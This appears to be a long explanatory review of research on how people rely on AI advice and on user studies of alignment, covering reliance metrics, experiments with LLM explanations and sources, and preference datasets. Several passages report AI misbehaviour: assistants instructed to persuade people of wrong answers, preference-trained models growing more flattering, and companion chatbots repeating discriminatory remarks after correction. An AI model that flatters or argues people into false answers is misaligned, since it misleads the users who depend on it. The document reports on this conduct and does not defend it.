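The discerning doctor, whose RSR is 0.9, would need an RAIR above 0.7 instead of 0.5. RAIR has three times the weight of RSR here because cases where the software is right and the doctor's first answer is wrong are three times as common as the reverse. If the software were less accurate, keeping correct first answers would matter more.

Accuracy can also rise without any improvement in judgement. Schoeffer and colleagues consider a person who can't tell right advice from wrong and follows a share A of it at random. If there are two possible answers and the AI is right with probability p, the person's expected accuracy is

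A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p)

If an AI is right 70% of the time, people who follow 90% of its advice instead of half raise their expected accuracy from 50% to 66%. An experimenter who added explanations and saw this rise might conclude that the explanations helped people think, when they only made people more likely to follow the advice.

Luck is another problem in short experiments. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if seven of ten AI recommendations are correct and a person follows seven at random, the person will outperform the AI about 18% of the time.

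### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance among researchers. The views differ in how they classify the eight possible combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. The last column shows how many of the doctor's 100 decisions fall into each combination.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Doctor's decisions |
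|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 18 |
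| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 4 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 50 |

Researchers who take the traditional view compare a person's final answer with the AI's advice and ignore the answer the person gave before seeing it. This suits a hospital that employs a doctor to catch the software's mistakes. If the doctor's final answers repeat 16 of the software's 20 mistakes, the hospital needs to know that, whatever the doctor thought at first.

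Schemmer and colleagues take the appropriateness view, which suits a researcher who wants to know whether the software misled the doctor. They leave out cases where the person and the AI initially agree, because nobody can tell from the answers whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. But wrong advice can do harm even when it only confirms a mistake. A doctor who has misread an X-ray but has doubts might decide not to order another scan because the software agrees. RAIR and RSR would not capture this, though a rise in the doctor's confidence after the advice could reveal it.

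Researchers who take the dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues introduced, ask whether the technology's influence on people is beneficial or detrimental. The software led the doctor to correct 18 mistakes and make six new ones, a net gain of 12 correct answers that raised accuracy from 60% to 72%. The table's labels are confusing because "beneficial over-reliance" means adopting correct advice, whereas most researchers use "over-reliance" only for accepting wrong advice.

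### The studies in the review

Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for work published since 2018 and narrowed 729 results to 22 peer-reviewed papers. Ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The review excluded experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so these proportions don't describe the whole field.

Thirteen papers measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. Some of the others reported RAIR, which also captures rejection of correct advice. If researchers report only over-reliance, an intervention that makes people reject all advice will look like a complete success.

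Twenty of the 22 studies had participants answer in two or more steps, four used the concurrent design, and some used both. The average study had about 309 participants. Twenty studies used novices, mostly crowd workers, so their results may not apply to professionals. The tasks ranged from identifying birds to predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again.

In seven studies, the experimenters simulated the AI instead of running a real model. Simulation lets them decide which advice is wrong, but the errors they invent may be easier or harder to spot than a real system's.

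The formulas so far assume that a person either accepts or rejects the advice. For numerical answers, researchers can use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

The weight of advice is the change in a person's estimate divided by the difference between the AI's estimate and the person's first one. If someone values a house at $200,000, gets an estimate of $300,000 from the AI and settles on $250,000, the weight is 0.5. Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down, which would turn a weight of 0.25 into 4. They also call for new measures for generative AI, because people can use just part of its output.

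### Separating two kinds of loss

All three views grade a decision by its outcome. Suppose a doctor knows that the software is right on 90% of X-rays like the one on the screen, and that doctors are right on 60%. Following the software is sensible, but if its reading turns out to be wrong, the traditional measure counts the decision as over-reliance. Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), call this outcome-graded reliance and contrast it with strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right.

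Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn the strategy-graded idea into a measure. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's advice, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and chooses between them. They compare four scores, shown here for the doctor with 100 X-rays.

| Score | How to calculate it | Result |
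|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always follow whichever of the two is better overall, here the software | 80 |
| Benchmark | Make the ideal choice in every case | 90 |
| Benchmark at the doctor's reliance level | Make the best choices possible while following the software in 24 of the 40 disagreements, as the doctor did | 84 |
| Observed score | Count the doctor's correct final answers | 72 |

The benchmark is 90 because at least one of the doctor and the software was right on 90 X-rays. The ideal decision-maker reaches 84 by following the software on 24 of the 30 X-rays where only the software was right and keeping the doctor's answer on the other 16 disagreements. The doctor was right on ten of those 16.

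The 6-point gap between 90 and 84 is the reliance loss, which comes from following the software too rarely or too often. The 12-point gap between 84 and 72 is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong X-rays. The doctor therefore lost twice as many points by failing to tell good advice from bad as by following the software too rarely or too often. To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between benchmark and baseline, which is the most that combining the two sources could gain.

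The doctor under-relies on the software by this measure, following it in 60% of disagreements when the ideal is 75%. But the doctor over-relies by Schoeffer and colleagues' definition, agreeing with the software more often (84%) than the software is correct (80%). Guo and colleagues point to the same contradiction in published research. People working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should follow it more, yet researchers find that most of the loss comes from accepting its mistakes.

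Following AI advice too often and following it on the wrong questions call for different design changes. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which participants answered law-school admission test questions with AI advice. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Showing participants which kinds of question the AI got wrong would probably have helped more than telling them its overall accuracy.

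How the loss divides depends on the benchmark. The benchmark of 90 is high because it assumes that the ideal decision-maker can always tell who is right. Suppose instead that nothing about the 40 disputed X-rays shows which ones the software has misread. The best policy is then to follow the software every time, which lowers the benchmark to 80. Someone who follows the software in 24 of the 40 cases, chosen at random, can expect to score 72, the same as the doctor. All of the doctor's loss therefore counts as reliance loss under this benchmark, even though the doctor's answers are the same as before.

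Guo and colleagues deal with this by also calculating a lower benchmark, grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group. Their conclusions about the three experiments they reanalysed held with both benchmarks. The measure applies only to choices between two answers, so it does not cover someone who settles on a house price between their own estimate and the AI's.

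## What experiments on reliance have found

In 2021 Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. One likely reason is that people seldom study an explanation closely, and take its fluency or mere presence as a sign of competence. Experiments in the early 2020s cast doubt on much of what researchers in explainable AI had hoped, which was that explanations would help people trust AI when they should. For example, a doctor who saw why software had marked a fracture could accept the readings that had good reasons behind them and reject the others.

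The same year, Buçinca and colleagues tried to make people think before they saw the advice, for instance by having them answer first or wait. This reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants tended to dislike the designs that helped most. The effect of explanations on reliance became more important with LLMs, because chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked.

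### Explanations, sources and contradictions

For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and the participant ended up agreeing with it in nine of those. Participants said they judged answers by the explanations, wanted sources, and grew suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself.

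The team then tested these features in an experiment with 308 US adults. Each participant answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, with help from a fictional LLM called Theta. The researchers did not tell participants that Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four. Theta's replies included an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The researchers had prepared the replies in advance using ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine built on LLMs. They defined an explanation as the facts offered to support an answer, which need not reflect how the model arrived at it.

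| Theta's reply | Participants who agreed when Theta was right | Participants who agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Without sources, participants rated Theta's justification at 5.52 out of 7 when the explanation supported a right answer and 5.51 when it supported a wrong one. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

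Participants agreed with a bare answer more often when it was wrong, probably because the wrong answers sounded more plausible. The team had deliberately picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Even with sources, participants accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. Some of them would have made the same mistakes unaided, but we can't tell how many from the data because the study used a concurrent design.

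Whether a designer should show sources alone or add an explanation depends on how often the LLM is right. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 31.8% of the time with sources alone and 23.1% with sources and an explanation. When it was right, adding the explanation raised their accuracy from 73.4% to 79.9%. If those rates held for other LLMs, sources alone would lead to more correct answers only when the LLM was right less than about 57% of the time. A designer who cared about overall accuracy would therefore add explanations to any chatbot that was right more often than that, although users would then catch fewer of its mistakes.

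Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, participants who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The people who click may be more careful to begin with, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. Even participants who clicked were usually wrong, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Some participants wrote that the presence of sources made an answer more credible, so a chatbot that cites irrelevant pages might gain credibility without giving users a way to catch its errors.

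The evidence on contradictions is weaker. Three of the 12 explanations Theta gave for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. But Kim and colleagues didn't assign the contradictions at random, and those three questions may differ from the other nine in other ways, such as being easier to reason about.

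Participants in this experiment could open Theta's sources but were asked not to search the web. By contrast, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, let 199 people consult whatever they liked while answering six questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and recorded the pages they visited. Participants still relied on the chatbot too much. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots rather than on the answer itself. Some checked regardless, and others trusted the chatbot by default. Participants also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm manner.

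### Learning from an assistant's record

Someone who uses the same assistant repeatedly can also judge it by its record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people do this. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

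On the first four questions, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer, an "unhelpful" one always for the wrong answer, and a "mixed" one for the right answer half the time. On the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, while others got no feedback. The table shows how many switched on the fifth question in the first three experiments, all with psychology students at one US university.

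| Experiment | Feedback | Fifth question | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | One the student was unsure about | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | One the student was unsure about | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Yes | One the student was confidently right about | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | No | One the student was confidently right about | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

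Students followed the helpful assistant far more than the unhelpful one when they got feedback, but without feedback the gap between 38% and 48% was small enough to be chance. Experiment 3 is better evidence that feedback caused the difference, because the researchers randomly assigned students to get feedback or not, whereas they ran experiments 1 and 2 at different times.

The final sample in Experiment 3 was 420 students, 217 of whom got a one-line recommendation instead of a conversation. These 217 switched answers less often than the students who had a conversation, but when they were given feedback, the assistant's track record still mattered, with 25% following a helpful assistant and 6% an unhelpful one. So students may simply have learned how reliable the assistant's answers were, without developing any special trust through conversation.

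In experiment 3, the assistant's final answer was always wrong and students had started out right, with an average confidence of 95%, so everyone who switched was over-relying by the usual count. Feedback protected students from the assistant that had always been wrong. But those who had watched an assistant get four out of four right gave up a correct answer more often (67%) than those who never learned its record (38%), so the 67% is not a success for feedback. Switching was arguably sensible, since a perfect record is a good reason to doubt oneself. The danger is that a good record also makes a rare error, or a deliberate deception, more persuasive.

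Students without feedback were harder to persuade of false claims than of true ones. In the first four conversations of experiment 3, when the assistant disagreed with them, it changed their minds 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But after resisting several false claims, they were no warier of the assistant on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant is unreliable. Outside the laboratory, people often can't get the confirmation they would need. Someone who follows a chatbot's dietary advice may wait months for a result, and then not know whether the diet caused it.

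In experiment 4, the team compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave feedback throughout. They retained 386 US adults recruited online. Participants' final answers matched the LLM's on 83% of questions and the human advisers' on 65%, including questions on which the adviser supported the participant's original answer. On the final question, where the adviser always disagreed, 90% of participants switched when the LLM had a perfect record and 55% when it had a mixed record. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

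The human advisers were other participants, defending answers the researchers had assigned them, often on subjects they knew little about. Even when defending the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the LLM, and their messages were about a quarter as long. The study compared a fluent, well-informed chatbot with a stranger of ordinary knowledge, so the result may not hold if the human adviser is a doctor or a teacher. It also doesn't show that people prefer advice labelled as coming from AI, since the researchers didn't tell participants which kind of adviser they had (though 94% of those with the LLM guessed correctly).

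In all four experiments, the conversations took place in one sitting and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so people with more at stake might have been harder to persuade. The assistants also had instructions to persuade, and a chatbot that is wrong by accident may argue less forcefully for its mistake.

Feedback can also make people less willing to take good advice. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify cities from photographs with an AI that was right 70% of the time and displayed an average confidence of 60%, 70% or 80%. Only about a quarter of participants noticed when the displayed confidence was too high or too low. The AI's advice raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its confidence was accurate, but only 7.2 points when it was overconfident and 6.5 when it was underconfident.

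In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues disclosed the mismatch and gave feedback during practice. About three quarters now noticed it. They accepted less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice, but they also trusted its predictions less and rejected more of its correct advice, so their results didn't improve. Because participants got the disclosure and feedback together, it's hard to tell which of the two lowered their trust.

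### When trust falls but behaviour stays the same

In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students rated the unhelpful assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had just taken its final piece of advice. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a task closer to ordinary work. Its program, also called PaperTrail, splits an LLM's answer and its source papers into separate claims and matches them up, so users can see which claims in the answer lack support and which relevant claims from the papers the answer leaves out.

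Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers each edited two LLM-written texts of about 300 words on plans for exploring Mars, one with PaperTrail and one with an ordinary interface that showed passages from the sources. Average trust in the LLM was 4.22 out of 7 with the ordinary interface and 3.68 with PaperTrail, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.015). The team measured reliance by how much of the LLM's wording participants kept, from 0 for a complete rewrite to 1 for no changes. Reliance averaged 0.73 with the ordinary interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail, not a significant difference (p = 0.313).

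Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer three explanations for why people who trusted the LLM less didn't edit more:

- Learning a complicated new interface may have used up the effort that participants would otherwise have put into editing.
- Participants may have trusted PaperTrail to warn them of problems, and so felt safe leaving the rest of the text alone.
- PaperTrail may have raised some people's trust and lowered others', so that the effects on their editing cancelled out.

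The first explanation has the most support. Participants had about 20 minutes per task, the system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question, and over half of them complained about time. One wrote that they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The second is plausible, and if it is right, some of what the team counted as reliance on the LLM was really reliance on PaperTrail. The evidence for the third is mixed. Reliance scores spread out more with PaperTrail (a standard deviation of 0.29 against 0.21), but trust scores didn't, and they should have if some participants had gained trust while others lost it.

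There may also be nothing to explain, because a non-significant result can be compatible with a sizeable change as well as with no change. If each participant's two reliance scores correlated at 0.5, which is a guess, the averages and standard deviations give a rough 95% confidence interval for the change of about −0.08 to +0.12. PaperTrail could therefore have led people to rewrite another 8% of the text, or to leave another 12% alone. To show that nothing important changed, the researchers would have to decide in advance how small a change is too small to matter, then recruit enough people to rule out anything bigger. Ruling out changes of more than about three percentage points either way would take roughly 300 people.

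The measure could also miss an important change, since correcting a false crew size might alter only one word, far fewer than the 50 that might change when someone polishes a sound paragraph. The team didn't assess the quality of the edited texts, so we don't know whether participants removed the errors that PaperTrail pointed out. The team also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, including some who had rushed through without using the tools. Excluding people who rushed is reasonable in a test of the tools, but they may be the ones who rely on an LLM most.

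Some of the fall in trust may have come from irritation with a slow, cluttered screen. Participants rated PaperTrail less usable than the ordinary interface (4.48 against 5.05), and those who found an interface less usable also tended to trust the LLM less. The study gives good reason not to assume that lower trust ratings mean more careful behaviour, but it is weak evidence that showing people which claims are unsupported has no effect on what they do.

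### Do people and AI do better together?

All of these experiments measure whether people follow advice. An employer may care more about whether people with AI get better results than people or AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. Each effect size is one comparison of performance, and an experiment can supply several. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

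The measure g, known as Hedges' g, puts results from different tasks on one scale:

g = J × (average with AI − average of the comparison) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary within the groups, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples' tendency to exaggerate differences. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.53 means that people with AI score about 5 points higher than people alone, so the average person with AI beats roughly 70% of people without it. A g of −0.35 means that people with AI score 3.5 points lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever scores higher.

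Both results can be true at once, as in the X-ray example, where the doctor's accuracy rose from 60% to 72% with the software but stayed below the 80% the software scored by itself. The comparison with people alone covers 451 experiments, while the comparison with the better of the person and the AI rests on 171 effect sizes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. The second comparison also makes the combination look slightly worse than it is, because the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have been raised by chance.

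Neither average predicts what will happen in a particular workplace. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that real differences, rather than chance, account for 92.9% of the variation between results in the comparison with people alone and 93.8% in the comparison with the better of the two (a statistic called I²). The experiments differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and some measured speed while others measured accuracy or creative quality. Without the experiments that had unusually extreme results, the averages shrank to 0.45 and −0.20. Gains over people alone were also larger in smaller experiments, so the average of 0.53 may be somewhat too high.

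AI agents did nearly all the work of this review. Starting from an initial set of papers, they followed citations forwards and backwards until they had 15,495 records. They kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts and 420 after trying to read the full papers, then extracted and combined the numbers. The system repeats the process on a schedule, so its estimates will change as researchers publish new experiments. But it accepts only peer-reviewed work, so its evidence will usually lag behind the newest models.

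The team checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and so did an AI agent from a different company's model family. The agent agreed with 90% of the decisions based on titles and abstracts, but a checker that rejected everything would have agreed nearly as often, because the system rejected about 84% of records at this stage. The agent found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. This is encouraging, but a sample of 30 can't rule out errors in as many as one paper in ten. Vaccaro and colleagues call for larger, independent audits.

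The best reason to believe the overall pattern is that an earlier review by the same team found it using conventional methods. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23). The two reviews have almost no experiments in common. The later figure of −0.35 doesn't show that combinations have got worse, since the confidence intervals overlap widely.

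In the earlier review, combinations of people and AI outperformed both when people were better than the AI on their own (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people classified bird pictures with 81% accuracy and an AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they scored only 69%. A person made the final decision in nearly all the experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, combinations in which a person makes the final decision will tend to do worse than the AI alone as AI improves, unless people find other ways to divide the work.

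The 2024 review found that explanations made no significant difference. The 2026 review found that people improved more on their solo performance when the AI gave explanations, though the team tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests and treats the result as exploratory. This result doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments in which explanations increased over-reliance. When an AI outperforms people, they score higher if they follow it more often, whether or not their judgement improves.

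## User studies of alignment

Studies of alignment rarely have a known correct answer, because the right output depends on what somebody wants. Researchers therefore have to get the standard from participants, whereas in a reliance experiment they already know the answer, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. Some researchers ask people to judge what AI should do, some watch people try to steer a system, and some redesign the interface through which people give feedback.

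### Asking people what AI should do

Raters usually choose between two responses, which is quick but doesn't record how strongly they prefer one or why. Ratings capture strength of preference, and researchers can turn them into a ranking but can't recover ratings from a ranking. However, people use scales differently, so two people who like a response equally may rate it 70 and 90.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings and free text from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, recruited in late 2023 from 75 countries. The participants included samples from the UK and the US that roughly matched the census. They first rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and wrote a few sentences telling an AI model how to behave. They then talked to LLMs, 21 in all, about subjects of their own choosing, some neutral and some personal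 or controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses.

The qualities that participants called important in the survey corresponded only weakly to the reasons they later gave for choosing a response. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) found a similar gap between datasets. Tone came up in 25.5% of people's general statements in PRISM, and fairness in 11.5%. In a dataset where people explained why they preferred a particular response, tone came up in 3.6% of explanations and fairness in 0.7%, while directness came up more often than in PRISM. These are keyword counts from different people, so the difference in what they were asked may not explain the whole gap. But it makes sense that people would state principles when asked a general question and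 focus on complaints when judging a specific answer.

Free-text answers can leave out things that respondents care about. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyses the PRISM statements, treats them as "top of mind" preferences that probably reflect what respondents had recently seen in the media. Someone who didn't mention privacy, for example, may still care about it a great deal.

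Researchers can also ask about values directly. *A Framework of Fundamental Values for Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) compared how 72 participants and five language models rated 49 values in scenarios such as healthcare and education. The models tended to agree that AI should uphold "Choose Own Goals", while most participants disagreed. However, a model's answers to a questionnaire may not match what it does when given a task.

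All of these methods assume that people have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often have none and make up an answer on the spot. In their study, removing the least consistent raters from existing feedback data changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Whether a developer should remove such raters depends on what their judgments are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for these judgments: extension, evidence and authority. Erratic answers are mistakes if raters are there to apply the developer's own standards, but if they are there to speak for the public, removing them means ignoring part of the public, perhaps the people who found the question hard.

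### Who gives the feedback

PRISM's most useful result is that the choice of raters affects how well the selected LLM suits the wider population. Kirk and colleagues drew groups from the US sample, let each group pick the LLM it rated highest on average, and calculated how everyone else had rated that LLM. Groups of ten made worse choices for the population than groups of 100, and groups of 100 men made worse choices than groups of 100 people drawn from the whole sample. Groups of 100 white participants did slightly better than mixed groups for the population as a whole but worse for participants who weren't white, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed this difference.

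Even a perfectly representative group of participants would not solve every problem. The most popular LLM in the US had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared alongside three others.

The options shown to raters also limit what they can express. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a grieving person who would like a reply that draws on their faith. If every response offered is secular, the person's choice cannot show this preference. The team asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses written to represent different values, then compared their choices with the answers 21 LLMs gave to the same everyday requests. In English, the LLMs' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. Standard training methods could not learn the missing preferences even from the PRISM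 dataset.

The team remedied this by asking one model to write four responses that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one response reflecting traditional values rose from 15% to 60%. A researcher who finds that people in different countries prefer similar responses should therefore check how much the responses differed.

### The same raters two years later

In September 2025, 530 of the PRISM participants returned for a second study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The team had used the PRISM ratings to train two versions of a small Llama model. One was trained on everyone's ratings together, and the other also adapted to each person. Participants talked to both without knowing which was which. They also talked to the original model and to a model that received a written description of the participant.

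After the first response, participants chose the individually adapted model 31.8% of the time, the model trained on everyone's ratings 28.5%, the original model 22.0% and the model with the written description 17.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on a varied group of people, and adapting to the individual added little.

Training on preferences also made the models more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend, according to an AI grader. Participants rated responses with these traits higher, even after the analysis controlled for length. Length also had a large effect: each extra 100 characters in a first response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. The trained models were better aligned with participants' choices, but those choices partly favored flattering and longer responses.

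The study also found that participants' preferences varied with how they were measured. Participants rated and ranked the same four conversations one after the other, yet the two methods agreed on the favourite only 68.8% of the time. Stated preferences matched behaviour, such as which model a participant spoke to first, even less often, at roughly 30% to 39%.

### Steering an agent that organises a seminar

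People often can't say what they want until they see a system act, and a study of single responses will miss this. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that schedules university seminars by email and studied how people aligned it with their wishes. The agent tracks who has replied, proposes the next step and drafts the messages. The user can edit written policies, such as how long to wait before a reminder, and the agent reuses those edits later. When a speaker asks for something no policy covers, such as presenting by video, the agent stops and asks the user.

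Ten people from the researchers' university used the system on two consecutive days to fill four dates with four speakers. LLMs played the speakers, so several weeks of correspondence took minutes and there was no risk of offending real professors. Participants' rating of how much they relied on the system rose from 4.90 to 5.75 out of 7 (p = 0.02). Their comfort with letting it draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8, and their comfort with letting it also send them rose from about 3 to about 4.3.

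Long and colleagues then tried the agent on three real events with two organisers, who invited 27 speakers in all and approved every action the agent took. Both organisers found it useful. One said it saved a lot of time, but went back to the simulation during the deployments because "real life is super complex".

### Whether comfort shows alignment

The rise in comfort between the two days is not good evidence of alignment, because it may have come from participants practising the task and getting used to the screen rather than from the agent coming closer to doing what they wanted. The study had no comparison group with an agent that forgot participants' edits overnight. If comfort had risen just as much in such a group, familiarity would be the better explanation.

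Users who are comfortable with an agent can also check its work less and so miss problems. One participant said that, because the agent flagged unusual cases, "I skim" the rest. Another planned to spend less time reading individual replies on the second day. In a separate test on 100 messages, the component that flags unusual cases was right about 93% of the time. Even with that accuracy, someone who skims because they expect a warning is less likely to notice a case the component fails to flag. Participants also reported less effort on the second day, which could be because the drafts were better or because they read them less carefully.

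Comfort did not rise equally for everything, and it hardly changed for letting the agent send clarification emails without approval. One participant explained that these emails usually fall outside the plan and need a second look. This is some evidence that participants had not merely warmed to the system, since they would then probably have relaxed about those emails too. With ten participants, though, the study could easily have missed a real change.

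Satisfaction, like comfort, is a weak measure because a system can raise it by agreeing with its users, whether or not it serves them better. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), a study of 1,000 people, participants were somewhat more satisfied with a chatbot that shared their opinion.

The results from *DoubleAgents* show that people became willing to delegate more, but give weaker evidence that the agent deserved the extra delegation. Two of its developers later wrote *SPEAR*, which warns against assuming that greater trust, less checking or broader delegation is beneficial. A stronger test would have the agent double-book a date on the second day and record which participants noticed. Researchers could also show participants the sent emails a week later and ask which ones they regretted.

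### Correcting a companion

Unlike the *DoubleAgents* participants, who had tools for correcting the agent, users of AI companions (chatbots that play a friend or romantic partner) often have to improvise. *User-Driven Value Alignment* (Fan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) drew on 77 social media posts complaining of discriminatory remarks by companions, 48 of them about misogyny. It also drew on interviews with 20 experienced users, who thought aloud as they tried to correct a companion.

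The users had seven strategies:

- rewinding the conversation, or regenerating or rewriting the reply
- giving the reply a low score
- reasoning with the companion
- persuading it gently
- getting angry with it
- editing the description of its character
- stepping outside the story with a note marked "out of character"

How users responded to an AI companion often depended on how they thought it worked. Those who saw it as a machine tended to regenerate its replies or give them low scores. Those who saw it as a baby tried to teach it, and those who saw it as an actor in a role changed the role.

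Quick fixes often didn't last. An "out of character" note usually produced an apology, but users found the prejudice came back. Rewinding a conversation erased memories they cherished. Many thought patient teaching worked better over time, but one user argued with a companion for several hours, changed nothing and ended up exhausted. The same user had made a companion gentler through long conversation, but said it would still make discriminatory remarks to a new account, so the improvement seemed limited to the original account.

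Fan and colleagues state that they studied perceived, short-term effectiveness. They recruited people who had complained in public and tried to correct an AI companion, which leaves out anyone who gave up at once or never noticed a problem. Still, their study shows that continued use does not necessarily indicate satisfaction, since some participants stayed with a companion that had hurt them because they couldn't bear to lose the relationship.

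Letting users correct an AI companion also carries risks. Fan and colleagues worry that companies could use it to avoid fixing their own products, and that malicious users could teach a companion worse behaviour. They suggest combining user control with limits set by experts, and accept that it may sometimes be better to stop using a system than to keep repairing it.

### The interface as part of the method

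In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) argues that the screen people use to give feedback affects alignment, and that researchers too often treat it as a technical detail. Shi's example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, for which OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons, compared with one from a choice between two.

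Shi proposes a reference model, a standard way of breaking such a screen into stages. The system first selects which outputs to show and transforms them into a form people can take in. It then puts them on a display people can explore. People examine and compare the outputs, then give feedback that developers can use for training. Shi describes six existing interfaces in these terms, which makes their differences easy to see. Four of them end by collecting comparisons, deriving them from rankings or groups, or showing material in new ways, while the simplest just put two outputs side by side.

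One of Shi's cases is DxHF, a tool for comparing two long answers. An LLM splits each answer into short claims that each contain one piece of information. The interface fades the less relevant claims and draws lines between similar claims, so a reader can see where the answers differ without holding both in memory.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested DxHF, a tool for comparing pairs of answers, with 160 people. Each person compared five pairs with DxHF and five in an ordinary side-by-side view. Accuracy was 66.3% with DxHF and 61.6% without it (p = 0.029), but comparisons with DxHF took 18 seconds longer on average. The gain in accuracy was larger, at 6.4 percentage points, among people who were less than fully certain.

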